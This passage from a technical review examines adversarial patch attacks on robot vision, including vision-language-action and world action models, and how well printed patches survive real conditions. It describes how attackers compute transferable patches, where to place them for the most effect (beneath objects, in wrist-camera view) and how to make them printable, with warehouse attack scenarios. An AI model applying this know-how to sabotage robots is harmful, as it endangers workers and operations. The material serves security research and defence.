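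A hiding patch could do more harm on an overhanging load, which only the cameras can detect, than on a person standing in the aisle, whom the laser scanner can also detect near the floor. Robots that use a single camera instead of a laser scanner to save money lack even that protection.

A scanner also doesn't prevent unnecessary braking. If a patch makes an empty aisle look blocked, the camera software can stop the vehicle even though the scanner detects nothing. Liu and colleagues concentrated on making obstacles look farther away because a collision is worse than unnecessary braking. On a vehicle with a working scanner, though, unnecessary braking may be more likely. It was also easier to cause in Jiang and colleagues' depth test, where the patch made the parked car look too near more often than too far away, with every network and at every distance.

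## Robots that act on images without a separate object detector

Some newer robots use one neural network to turn camera images directly into movements. A patch in view can disrupt a movement, and engineers have no missing box or wrong label to inspect, as they do when an object detector makes a mistake. Researchers have tested this mainly on simulated arms that handle household objects on a table. A few have also used real arms, but none of the experiments took place in a warehouse.

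### How an image becomes a movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and returns a command for the arm. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in OpenVLA, a public model of this type. An image encoder turns each small region of the image into a list of numbers. A second component converts these lists into the format a language model uses for words. The language model combines them with the instruction, and a final component turns the result into a command. The command typically has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

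Many of these models return a series of commands at once. Some start from random numbers and refine them in several steps into a smooth movement. Researchers call any program that chooses a robot's movements a policy.

A world action model also learns how the scene changes as the robot acts. *PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs. LingBot-VA first predicts an internal representation of the coming scene, then computes movements from it. Cosmos Policy computes the future scene and the movements together. FastWAM skips the prediction when it controls a robot and computes movements from its internal representation of the current image. It returns 32 commands at a time, and in the paper's tests the robot carried out the first ten before the model processed new images.

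In all these designs, information passes from the image to the movement through a weighted average called attention:

$$y = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here *v* is the content of image region *j*, and *a* is the weight that the content receives. The weights add up to 1.

As an invented example, let the content of each region be a sideways movement in centimetres. The region with the bottle has a value of 5 and a weight of 0.8, and the rest of the table has a value of 0. The result is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the gripper moves 4 cm towards the bottle. Someone then lays a patch on the table. The patch's region has a value of −5 and a weight of 0.6, and the bottle's weight falls to 0.3:

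0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1.5

The gripper now moves 1.5 cm away from the bottle. The bottle's value is still 5, and a detector given the same image might still draw a correct box around it. A real model uses long lists of numbers as contents and computes many such averages in sequence, but a patch can interfere in the same two ways, by changing the weights or by changing the contents.

An object detector discards a box with a low score. But when a robot computes movements directly from images, a command to move −1.5 cm is as valid as one to move 4 cm, so nothing in this calculation would make the software reject it.

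One bad movement can also have lasting effects. Wu and colleagues showed FastWAM a patch only for its first decision in each task. Once the patch was gone, the model's commands were again close to those it would have given from the same position without a patch. But the arm was no longer where it would have been, and its path stayed different. The path departed further from normal when the patch remained in view.

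### Changing the representation before the command

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch that its researchers computed against one policy, FastWAM, and tested on FastWAM and four others. The attacker has only FastWAM's weights. The other policies are two world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and two vision-language-action models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA). In the simulation, the patch is a 25 cm square that lies on the table beneath an object the robot has to handle.

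The researchers designed the patch to change the last internal representation that FastWAM forms before it computes the commands. A patch that caused one particular wrong movement, such as a turn to the left, would not work in every task, because that movement is sometimes correct. They ran the model on each scene with and without the patch, keeping the instruction, the arm's position and the random starting numbers the same, and looked for the patch colours that made the two representations differ most.

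They measured the difference in two ways, which gave two versions of the patch:

$$D_R = \frac{\lVert h_p - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} \qquad\qquad D_C = 1 - \cos(h_p, h)$$

Here *h* is the representation without the patch and *h*ₚ is the representation with it. The first measure is the size of the change relative to the size of *h*. The second depends only on the angle between *h* and *h*ₚ.

Suppose *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the patch changes it to (6, 8), the first measure is 5/5 = 1, but the second is 0 because the direction is the same. If the patch changes it to (4, −3), the length stays at 5 and the direction turns by 90 degrees, so the first measure is about 1.41 and the second is 1. The calculation is the same for FastWAM's representation, which consists of 32 much longer lists of numbers.

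The researchers averaged the difference over ten tasks and random rotations and changes in brightness and contrast. The robot has a fixed camera and a camera on the arm's wrist, so the researchers projected the same patch into both views with the correct perspective and let nearer objects cover it, similar to the rendering in the cargo study.

Earlier attacks, including the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack, also targeted internal representations, but a large internal change does not always affect the robot's movement. Wu and colleagues computed patches against three layers of FastWAM at a time. The simulated robot still completed 47.5% of its tasks when they chose the layers where a short trial had changed the representation most, but 1.5% when they chose the layers where the change most affected the input to the movement calculation. A region's content can change greatly without affecting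 the movement if the region's weight is close to zero. The last representation before the command is also a sensible target, because few later calculations could cancel the change.

Targeting a representation may also help a patch work on other models. Lu and colleagues observed that one earlier method, which targeted the robot's movements directly, produced patches that looked like the robot's own gripper. They took this as a sign that the pattern was too closely tied to one robot and scene.

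### Results with a control patch

The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In a typical Spatial task, the arm must pick up the bowl between two other dishes. In the Object tasks, it puts a named item, such as a can of soup, in a basket. Goal tasks include opening a particular drawer, and the Long tasks are longer. The researchers computed the patches on Long alone and tested them on all four suites, with 400 runs for each policy and condition.

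| Policy | No patch | Random patch | First version (relative size) | Second version (angle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 49.25% | 50.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26.00% |

The policies completed 93% to 99% of their tasks without a patch and 24% to 50% with a computed one. A control patch of random colours, placed in the same position under an object, shows how much of that loss came from the computed pattern. With FastWAM, the random patch reduced success by 33 percentage points, more than half of the total loss, so a patch apparently does not need a computed pattern to disrupt this policy. With the other four policies, the random patch reduced success by 7 to 17 points, and the computed pattern reduced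 it by a further 38 to 56.

Compared with a random patch, the computed pattern made the least difference to FastWAM, the only policy the researchers had computed it against. In the Spatial suite it may have made no difference. FastWAM completed 55% of runs there with the random patch, 58% with the first computed version and 49% with the second.

The Object suite is the closest of the four to order picking, and it gives the clearest evidence that the pattern on the patch matters. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy completed all 100 runs with the random patch under the object. With the two computed patches, LaWAM completed 20 and 16 runs, and Cosmos Policy completed 8 and 7. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97% with the random patch to 35% and 36% with the computed ones. Neither the attacked policies nor the tasks in this suite were used to compute the patches.

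Such strong transfer is surprising because patches often transfer poorly between detectors. Lu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They compared the visual features of their source model with those of a model they wanted to attack and found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one set from the other. A pattern that disturbs one model is likely to disturb another that represents images in a similar way.

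In Lu and colleagues' simulations, transfer depended heavily on how closely the models were related. A patch computed against OpenVLA reduced the average success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model from 98.25% to 5.75%, but that of π0 only from 92% to 86%. *One Patch, Many Policies* reports a far larger effect on π0, and the patch's position is a likely reason. Lu and colleagues chose positions where the patch would not cover any objects. When the later study adapted their method to FastWAM and put the resulting patch under the object, π0 completed only 49% of its tasks. With a random patch in the same position, π0 completed 76.25%, still below the 86% in Lu and colleagues' test. This comparison is approximate because the two studies may have used different versions of π0.

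### Why the position matters so much

The researchers tested the effect of position by moving the finished patches to three fixed places on the table, at the lower left, centre and lower right of the fixed camera's view. With the first version of the patch, the five policies completed between 50% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the place, compared with 24% to 49% when the patch lay under the object. The second version gave similar results. FastWAM completed fewer tasks with a random patch under the object (62.25%) than with either computed patch at any of the three fixed places (73% to 86%).

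The wrist camera probably explains part of this. As the gripper approaches an object, whatever lies beneath it moves towards the middle of the camera's view, just when the arm needs to be most precise. The object's outline also appears against the pattern instead of the plain table.

Differences in which cameras' images contain the patch may also explain a disagreement about Cosmos Policy. Wu and colleagues computed a separate patch against each of three policies and inserted it into the fixed camera's image, away from the objects. The wrist camera's image had no patch. The strongest patch reduced FastWAM's success on the long tasks from 92.4% to zero. LingBot-VA still completed 87.2% and Cosmos Policy 89.2%, so they describe these two policies as substantially more resistant.

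But in *One Patch, Many Policies*, a patch computed against FastWAM cut Cosmos Policy's success rate on the Long suite from 94% to 10%. The patch lay under the object, where both cameras could see it, which may explain the drop. In Wu and colleagues' test on fixed images, Cosmos Policy's commands changed about twice as much when the patch appeared in both views as when it appeared only in the main one. A policy that seems resistant to a patch in one place may therefore be vulnerable to one elsewhere.

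### Choosing the object that the arm fails to handle

The result closest to a robot skipping an object comes from six tasks in the Long suite that involve two movable objects. The researchers moved each patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second, without recomputing it, and ran every policy 60 times. With the patch beneath the first object, 10 of 300 runs succeeded, compared with 7 of 300 when it was beneath the second.

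In most failed runs, the arm could still do useful work despite the patch. It handled the first object correctly in 253 of the 290 failed runs with the first version (87%) and in 265 of the 293 with the second (90%). In the videos, most failures occurred while the arm was working on the second object. π0 had the lowest rates, handling the first object correctly in 63% and 69% of its failures.

On an order-picking line, the equivalent would be an arm that packs the first item and fails on the second. A hiding attack has a similar outcome, but a conventional arm doesn't try to lift a product that its detector missed. A policy without a separate detector keeps sending commands, so the arm may knock over or drop an object that it cannot pick up.

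The order of the two objects makes the result harder to interpret. Errors build up over a long task, so the arm could finish with the first object and then fail for reasons unrelated to the patch's position. Counting how often the arm finishes with the first object when the patch lies beneath that object would help to separate the explanations.

This test also had no random patch. A random patch under the first object reduced average success across the five policies from 92% to 61% on the whole Long suite, so an arbitrary pattern would probably have caused some of the failures here too. The researchers did test four computed patches from other studies under the second object. Depending on the patch, 33 to 142 of 300 runs succeeded, so the choice of pattern made a large difference even in the same position.

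An attacker would have to place the patch under the product, for example on a shelf or the floor of a bin, which the sender of a parcel normally can't reach. In the simulation, the patch stayed on the table when the arm lifted the object. The study didn't test a pattern on the wrapping, which would move with the product.

### Trials on real arms

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-documented robot trial with a flat printed patch. The attacker can observe only the start of a robot's run, along with internal information from the model. The attacker places the patch on the part of the image that most influences how the model interprets the instruction, and chooses the patch's colours to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path.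 In simulated long tasks, the direction of movement mostly changed by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as the patch appeared.

In their physical test, Wang and colleagues mounted an 18 cm printed patch on a rigid support facing an overhead camera. OpenVLA controlled a robot arm that had to put a bottle in a pot or move a toy tiger from one bowl to another.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a sphere of 3 cm radius instead of a flat patch. They computed a pattern for its surface by querying two vision-language-action models, RDT and π0, without using their weights. They then 3D-printed the sphere and placed it near a two-armed Aloha robot. The robot's five tasks included adjusting a bottle and pressing a stapler.

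The table sets these trials beside the robot results from the other studies.

| Experiment | Pattern in the robot's view | Runs with the pattern | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Flat print | 50 for each of two tasks | 72% and 58% | 12% and 8% |
| Yang and colleagues, RDT | Printed sphere | Five tasks, number not given | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, π0 | Printed sphere | Five tasks, number not given | 60.2% | 28.4% |
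| Lu and colleagues | Flat print | 3 for each of three tasks | Not given | None succeeded |
| Wu and colleagues | Digital overlay | 10 for each of three tasks | Above zero | None succeeded |

Wang and colleagues' result is the most informative because they ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Successes fell from 36 to 6 in the first task and from 29 to 4 in the second, drops too large to be chance. They ran no robot trials with a control patch. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, random noise lowered OpenVLA's average success only from 76.5% to 71.7%, so an arbitrary print would probably not have caused drops as large as Wang's. But the effect of random colours on FastWAM shows that this depends on the policy and the position.

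Their simulated results need a similar correction. Wang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in 73% to 91% of runs, depending on the suite, when the attacker had seen the first 30 frames. But they count every failed task as a success, including tasks the robot would have failed anyway. When Lu and colleagues tested OpenVLA without a patch, it failed about 46% of the tasks in the Long suite. The 86.6% that Wang and colleagues report for that suite is therefore roughly double the normal failure rate.

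The results for the sphere are less certain. Yang and colleagues report no trials with a plain sphere, and an unfamiliar ball on the table might distract a policy whatever its pattern. Their text also overstates the effect on the real robot, giving the fall in success as 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for π0. According to their table, these figures are the share of the simulated effect that carried over to the real robot. Success fell by 25.6 percentage points for RDT and 31.8 for π0, in each case a little over half of its original level.

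Lu and colleagues call their robot trials qualitative. The robot attempted grasping, placing and manipulation tasks three times each, with the patch in different positions, and always failed. If that makes nine runs, a patch that works only two times out of three could have caused nine failures by chance. Their paper also has columns of success rates headed "physical", but these appear to come from the simulator. The heading refers to patches computed against a model trained on real-world recordings. One of these patches reduced an OpenVLA-OFT model's success rate from 98.25% to 40.25%, which is evidence that the patch transfers between models but little evidence of how well it would work when printed.

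In Wu and colleagues' method, software replaces part of the main camera's image with a patch each time the policy plans new movements. Their robot trial, which used a newly computed digital patch, showed that altered images can make a physical arm fail. However, the attack requires access to the software between the camera and the policy, and the trial did not test the effects of printing or lighting.

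*One Patch, Many Policies* also reports that both versions of its patch, when printed, disrupted a real robot. The paper describes this result only in words and leaves the set-up and figures to a supplement. The precise figures for choosing an object and moving the patch all come from simulation.

### What a moving wrist camera does to a flat patch

A wrist camera's angle to a patch changes as the arm moves. When a camera looks at a flat patch from an angle *φ* away from straight on, the patch appears shortened in one direction to this fraction of its full length:

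$$\frac{\text{apparent length}}{\text{full length}} \approx \cos\varphi$$

A flat 25 cm patch appears 25 cm long from straight above, 12.5 cm at 60 degrees off vertical and about 4 cm at 80 degrees, where the camera records little of the pattern's detail. A sphere looks equally large from every side. A bottle or box also keeps a substantial surface turned towards the camera, although the visible part changes with the angle.

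*Beyond the Patch* (2026) measured how much this matters in a simulation. The researchers trained a small neural network to move a gripper with a wrist camera to a can of tomato soup. Like a vision-language-action model, the network maps images directly to movements, but it is simpler because it takes no written instruction. The attacker has the network's weights. The researchers used the same method to compute one pattern for a mustard bottle and another for the top of a thin, flat block. They ran 500 attempts for each setting, all from positions where the network normally reached the soup.

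The patterns were meant to attract the gripper. The table therefore gives both how often the gripper went to the patterned object and how often it failed to reach the soup for any reason.

| Viewing angle | Flat patch: gripper went to it | Flat patch: missed the soup | 3D object: gripper went to it | 3D object: missed the soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| 10–20° | 61.4% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
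| 20–30° | 54.8% | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 50–60° | 27.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 48.8% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 44.2% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The flat patch worked almost as well as the bottle when seen from nearly straight on, but beyond 60 degrees it attracted the gripper less than half as often. The bottle also lost much of its effect at steep angles, so a three-dimensional shape only partly prevents this loss.

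The flat patch was better at making the robot miss the soup than at attracting the gripper. Even at the steepest angles, 44.2% of attempts failed. In a warehouse, a failed pick is a problem wherever the gripper ends up.

The researchers report no trials with an unpatterned bottle, so some of the failures may come from having another object in view. In another test, they compared the attracting pattern with a different pattern on the bottle, computed only to disturb the robot's movement. The robot missed the soup in 81.8% of attempts with the attracting pattern and 15.2% with the other, so the presence of a bottle can hardly account for most of the failures.

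That comparison also shows why a moving camera changes the attacker's goal. A pattern that only disturbs the arm may push the camera away until the pattern is out of view, after which the network's commands return to normal and the arm can recover. A pattern that draws the gripper toward it stays in view and grows larger in the image as the arm approaches.

Distance is the other difficulty, since a camera can make out only broad shapes from far away, while up close the pattern needs fine detail to fill the view. The researchers computed the pattern's broad shapes first, from distant views, and then added detail from nearer ones. The resulting pattern attracted the gripper in 80.4% of attempts, compared with 73.7% when they used all distances together from the start. It still worked better from far away, attracting the gripper in 97.4% of attempts that began 69 to 80 cm from the object and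 61.6% of those that began within 36 cm, perhaps because a gripper that starts close has less time to be drawn off course.

Yang and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the sphere does more harm when seen by the wrist cameras than by the overhead camera. Success fell by 16 to 21 percentage points when only the wrist cameras could see it, compared with 12 to 15 when only the overhead camera could. When all three cameras could see it, the reported drop was 31 to 40 points. A sphere with a radius of 5 cm did less harm than one with a radius of 3 cm, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the larger sphere often extending beyond the edge of the picture as the arms moved.

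The strong results for flat patches in *One Patch, Many Policies* are consistent with this. A patch beneath an object faces upwards, so it is clearly visible to a wrist camera as the gripper descends, and a fixed camera also covers the scene. In Wang and colleagues' robot trial, the print faced a stationary camera. A flat patch on the side of a bin, seen only by a wrist camera, would have neither advantage.

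### Patterned objects and a real robot

*Beyond the Patch* also tested two patterned objects, a cube and a cylinder, on a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm and a camera on its wrist. It tried each object 30 times in two settings. The robot had to reach a soup can in the first setting and another cube-shaped object in the second.

| Setting and patterned object | Gripper went to it | Missed the real target |
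|---|---|---|
| Soup can as target, patterned cube | 18 of 30 (60%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Soup can as target, patterned cylinder | 22 of 30 (73%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Cube-shaped target, patterned cube | 15 of 30 (50%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Cube-shaped target, patterned cylinder | 16 of 30 (53%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

In simulation, the gripper had gone to the same objects in 72% to 76% of attempts, so much of the effect carried over to the physical robot. When other things covered 40% to 70% of the patterned object, the gripper still went to it in 43% of attempts in the first setting and 37% in the second. When someone moved the object during the attempt, the rates were 47% and 40%.

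In the robot trials, an attempt counted as reaching an object if the gripper came within 10 cm of it, whether or not the robot picked anything up. The researchers report no robot trials with a flat patch or with an unpatterned cube or cylinder, so the evidence that three-dimensional objects have an advantage at steep angles comes only from the simulation.

The attack can work without the target network's weights if the attacker has those of a similar network. In simulation, a pattern computed against one network attracted the gripper in 79% of attempts with that network and in 57% to 71% with three others. But all four had learned the same simple reaching task, and a commercial picking policy might differ much more from the network the attacker has.

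The researchers give the example of a warehouse, where an object unpacked from a shipment could cause a wrong grasp or a collision. A sender can print on every side of a carton, which removes the main weakness of a flat patch. Of the shapes they tested on the robot, the cube is most like a parcel, and it attracted the gripper in 33 of 60 attempts.

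## How much of the effect survives printing and real conditions

A patch that fools a model in a digital test may do little once printed. Many published success rates come from such tests, which leave out most of the effects of printing, lighting and distance, so the rates may overstate how well patches work in practice. Three studies directly tested how these conditions affect patches. They used detectors that are now several years old, but the physical causes they examined have not changed.

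### Printed patches in public places

For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) computed 60 patches, each meant to make one of three detectors report a particular object, such as an apple, a bottle or a suitcase. They printed the patches about 25 cm wide on matte card, and 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of them with their phones in shops, streets and other public places.

An attack counted as a success if the detector drew a box with confidence above 0.3 that overlapped the patch by at least a tenth. The researchers ignored boxes more than twice the size of the patch, because these probably belonged to real objects behind it, such as a bench. For comparison, they pasted the same patches into ordinary photographs. The table gives the results for detectors whose weights the attacker had.

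| Detector | Chosen object, pasted | Chosen object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Much of this drop comes from the size of the patch in the image. The pasted patches filled 5 to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones usually filled about 2%. When a photographed patch filled 10 to 20%, the detectors reported the chosen object in 24 of 47 photographs (51%), about as often as with pasted patches of that size (45%). This suggests that printing alone did not ruin the patches, though 47 photographs are too few to be sure.

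The figures for "any object" are harder to interpret. Round patches often produced the label "doughnut" and square ones "kite", but a plain coloured disc or square might produce the same labels. Braunegg and colleagues give no success rates for control patches.

Attackers without the detector's weights rarely made it report the object they had chosen. When patches computed against one detector were tested on another, they worked in 5% or less of photographs in five of the six pairings. In the sixth, patches computed against SSD worked on Faster R-CNN in 14% of photographs, a higher rate than on SSD itself.

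### Road signs with realistic light and perspective

To get more images than anyone could photograph by hand, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, digitally added patches to street photographs containing 14,651 real road signs. They estimated the perspective and lighting from each sign and applied both to its patch. To check the method, they photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a real patch, and compared the digital patches with the real ones.

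The attacker had the detector's weights and used one patch for each type of sign. An attack counted as a success if the detector recognised the sign without the patch but missed or misclassified it with the patch, so the figures don't separate these two failures. The researchers also ran a simpler test, of a kind common in earlier work, in which they rotated one clean drawing of each sign by up to 15 degrees and pasted it onto random backgrounds.

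| Patches on the sign | Faster R-CNN: simple test | Faster R-CNN: realistic | YOLOF: simple test | YOLOF: realistic | DINO: simple test | DINO: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 25 × 25 cm | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| One, 25 × 50 cm | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Two, 25 × 50 cm | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test exaggerated the danger because the attacker computed and tested each patch on the same drawing of the sign, always in perfect light. Of the realistic conditions, lighting reduced the attack's success most. When the researchers left the lighting step out of the realistic test, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Perspective had a smaller effect.

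The paper's main finding, that existing attacks fail on most images, depends on patch size. The table covers a version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. In the main version, which has 100 classes, the smallest patch raised the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed or misclassified from 4.3% to 15.4%. With two large patches, the share was 50% to 73%, depending on the detector.

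Two large patches would cover about 37% of the face of a stop sign 91 cm across. The paper's main results include no control patches, so covering the sign may explain some of these failures. Hingun and colleagues argue that people would notice patches of this size. People are less likely to notice them in a warehouse than on a road, since parcels already carry large labels and nobody looks at each one.

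The benchmark uses patches drawn by software rather than printed ones, so a real attacker might do worse. But an attacker might do better by using more images than the benchmark's limit, which was five per class in the main version.

### One room under changing light

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) studied a printed patch in a room at Graz University of Technology. They attacked YOLOv3 with Lee and Kolter's method, which is designed to suppress every detection in the image. The scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They changed one condition at a time and then imitated each change digitally.

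The study measures a patch's success by the detector's mean average precision on the scene and has no yes-or-no definition of success. A lower score means a stronger patch.

Changes in size and angle had similar effects in the physical and digital tests, although the digital patch was stronger. Larger patches suppressed more detections. The patch still worked when tilted by up to 40 degrees, but stopped working when rotated more than about 20 degrees in its own plane. In the digital tests, it also had to be near its target, and had no effect on the tennis racket from more than about 400 pixels away.

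The researchers fixed the camera's exposure and made the room brighter. Once the image became overexposed, the detector did as well with the printed patch as it had without a patch. The digital patch worked at every brightness. The printed patch also failed under blue to violet light.

Schack and colleagues report in their abstract a discrepancy of up to 64% between the printed and the digital patch. The figure comes from one comparison under coloured light, where the detector scored 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one. It is the difference between the two scores divided by the larger, not the share of attacks that failed after printing. The gap remained even though they had trained a small neural network to match the digital colours to the real ones, which suggests that adjusting an image's colours can't fully reproduce the effect of a coloured lamp.

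A test of one patch in one scene can't establish general limits. The 20-degree limit may apply only to this patch, since Braunegg and colleagues designed theirs to work at every rotation.

### Where the effect is lost

The first loss occurs at the printer. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested.

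An attacker can avoid much of this loss by computing the patch from colours the printer can produce. In simulated aerial images, this restriction made the patch stronger against three of six models that label every pixel, and weaker against two of four object detectors. In tests of 11 further patches, palettes with equally vivid colours but different hues varied widely in strength, which does not support the researchers' initial suspicion that muted colours survive the camera better.

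The camera changes the colours again as it sets the exposure, corrects for the colour of the light, removes noise and compresses the image. There is less evidence on this step. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites earlier research in which differences between cameras strongly affected how reliably a patch worked.

The farther the camera is from a patch, the fewer pixels the patch covers. If a camera 1.5 m above a bin records an area 1.9 m wide with 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers about 1 mm, so a 10 cm patch is about 100 pixels wide. From 6 m away, the same patch is 25 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels across before detection, these widths fall to 33 and 8 pixels, and fine detail disappears.

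In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the success rate against one model fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 m to 3.6% at 50 to 63 m. Printed patches also weaken with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 of them and reports that the detector's average precision rose from 60% at the shortest distance to 85% at 9 m. The decline isn't always smooth. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes large spikes at some distances, which it attributes to lighting and losses in the camera.

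Moderate angles seem to matter less than distance. In the *APRICOT* photographs, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object in 21% of pictures taken from nearly straight on and 16% of those taken at up to 45 degrees. Only about 15 photographs were taken at steeper angles, although a camera on a robot's wrist would often view a patch that way. In the aerial simulation, the success rate against SegFormer-B0, one of the models that label every pixel, fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Success rates against the four object detectors showed no clear trend with angle and never exceeded 11%.

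Angle and position can also change which design works best. Woo and Lee placed patches on the roofs of cars and on the ground around them. On screen, the ground patches were the most effective. In the physical test, the roof patch worked better because it stayed in view more consistently.

Glare can erase the pattern completely. Suppose three dots on a patch have brightnesses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is the most the camera can record. If the light doubles and the exposure stays the same, the values should be 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, but the camera records all three as 1. A lamp reflected in plastic film could do this to part of a parcel. The *APRICOT* photographs can't show how often this would happen, because the researchers chose non-reflective card.

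There is little evidence on motion blur. Schack and colleagues blurred images digitally and found that a heavily blurred patch had no effect, but they didn't photograph a moving one. On a belt moving at 0.5 m/s, a parcel travels 2.5 mm during a 5 ms exposure, which is two or three pixels in the example above. During a 33 ms exposure it travels about 17 mm, enough to smear most of the detail on a 10 cm patch.

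Other items in a bin may cover part of the patch, and a soft bag may crease it. About a quarter of the *APRICOT* photographs show a bent patch, but the paper gives no separate success rate for them. The most relevant result comes from the Fetch robot trials in *Beyond the Patch*, where the gripper still went to a partly covered object in about 40% of attempts.

### Whether a picking cell suits the attacker better

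A picking cell has fixed cameras, steady light and short distances, so many of these losses should be smaller there than on a street. Two of the indoor experiments support this. In Na and colleagues' shelf experiment, printed patches hid products in roughly 75% of frames, compared with about 91% on digital images. Jia and colleagues' targeted patch worked about as often with the robot arm as on digital images, although they ran only 20 trials.

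In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) reported a much weaker attack under similar conditions. They used a camera half a metre from the object and a print-shop printer that costs about $35,000. Without a patch, two detectors recognised five objects with an average confidence of 0.97. Patches pasted into the image reduced this to 0.66, but the same patches in print reduced it only to 0.90. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the pasted patches would have hidden an object in two of the ten tests and the printed ones in none.

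The difference probably comes from how the researchers made the patches. Biton and colleagues used the default settings of DPatch and a later variant, and DPatch had been only slightly better than a random image in Lee and Kolter's test. Na and colleagues penalised colours that don't print well, and Jia and colleagues scanned their prints and corrected them. A short distance and steady light therefore don't make a patch work if the attacker hasn't prepared it for printing.

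Biton and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could adapt a patch to one fixed scene. They repeatedly projected a pattern onto the object, photographed it and adjusted the pattern, so the adjustments took the projector's and camera's errors into account. YOLOv3's confidence fell to 0 for a stop sign, 0.16 for a toy car and 0.15 for a cup, compared with 1.00, 0.96 and 0.65 with printed patches.

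This is good evidence that adapting to a scene helps, but the adapted patterns were also projected rather than printed. By one measure, the projected patterns changed the image about four times as much as the printed ones, so some of the effect may come from the bright light. The attacker also needs to keep a projector and a camera aimed at the object while calculating the pattern. An insider might manage that in a picking cell, but the sender of a parcel could not.

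A short distance also gives the detector a clearer view of the object. When Biton and colleagues projected a 4.5 cm pattern onto the toy car, it typically reduced the detector's confidence by less than 1% from half a metre away and by 77% from 1.5 m. Any farther away, the detector couldn't find the car even without a pattern. Patches may therefore work best on objects that are already hard to recognise.

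Even with a fixed camera, the parcels lie in different positions. Yuan and Zhang point out that a patch can't change once the attacker has placed it, so its effect depends on how the object lies, what surrounds it and how large it appears. A patch on one side of a box may end up facing the belt. A patch on the wall or floor of the cell avoids this problem, but someone has to get inside to put it there.

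The patch's position also matters because a large number of picks makes a rare failure serious mainly when the patch stays in the robot's cell. If a patch stays in the camera's view for 1,000 picks an hour and spoils 2% of them, it causes 20 failures an hour. But if a sender posts 100 parcels with patches that work 3% of the time, the robot misses about three of them, however many other parcels the site handles.

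No experiment described so far ran long enough to measure such low rates. Even if a patch caused no failures in 20 trials, at 95% confidence its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

All of this evidence comes from attacks that researchers staged. An attack on a working warehouse could be hard to recognise, because a parcel hidden by a patch leaves the same record as an ordinary missed parcel, with no bounding box and no pick. Staff would have to look at stored camera images to find the cause, so incident reports are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen.

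### Physical tests since 2025

Recent physical tests give conflicting results on how well patches survive. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates for 24 cm wide printed patches at different distances and angles. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar claim for patches in driving scenes.

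Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that corresponded to the range of aerial heights they wanted to test. RetinaNet still found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of photographs. The researchers calculate that the patch's true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% they had found in simulation, so the test doesn't show that printing weakened the patch. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and counting each position once raises the upper limit to about 35%. The only success came from a closer photograph outside the intended range.

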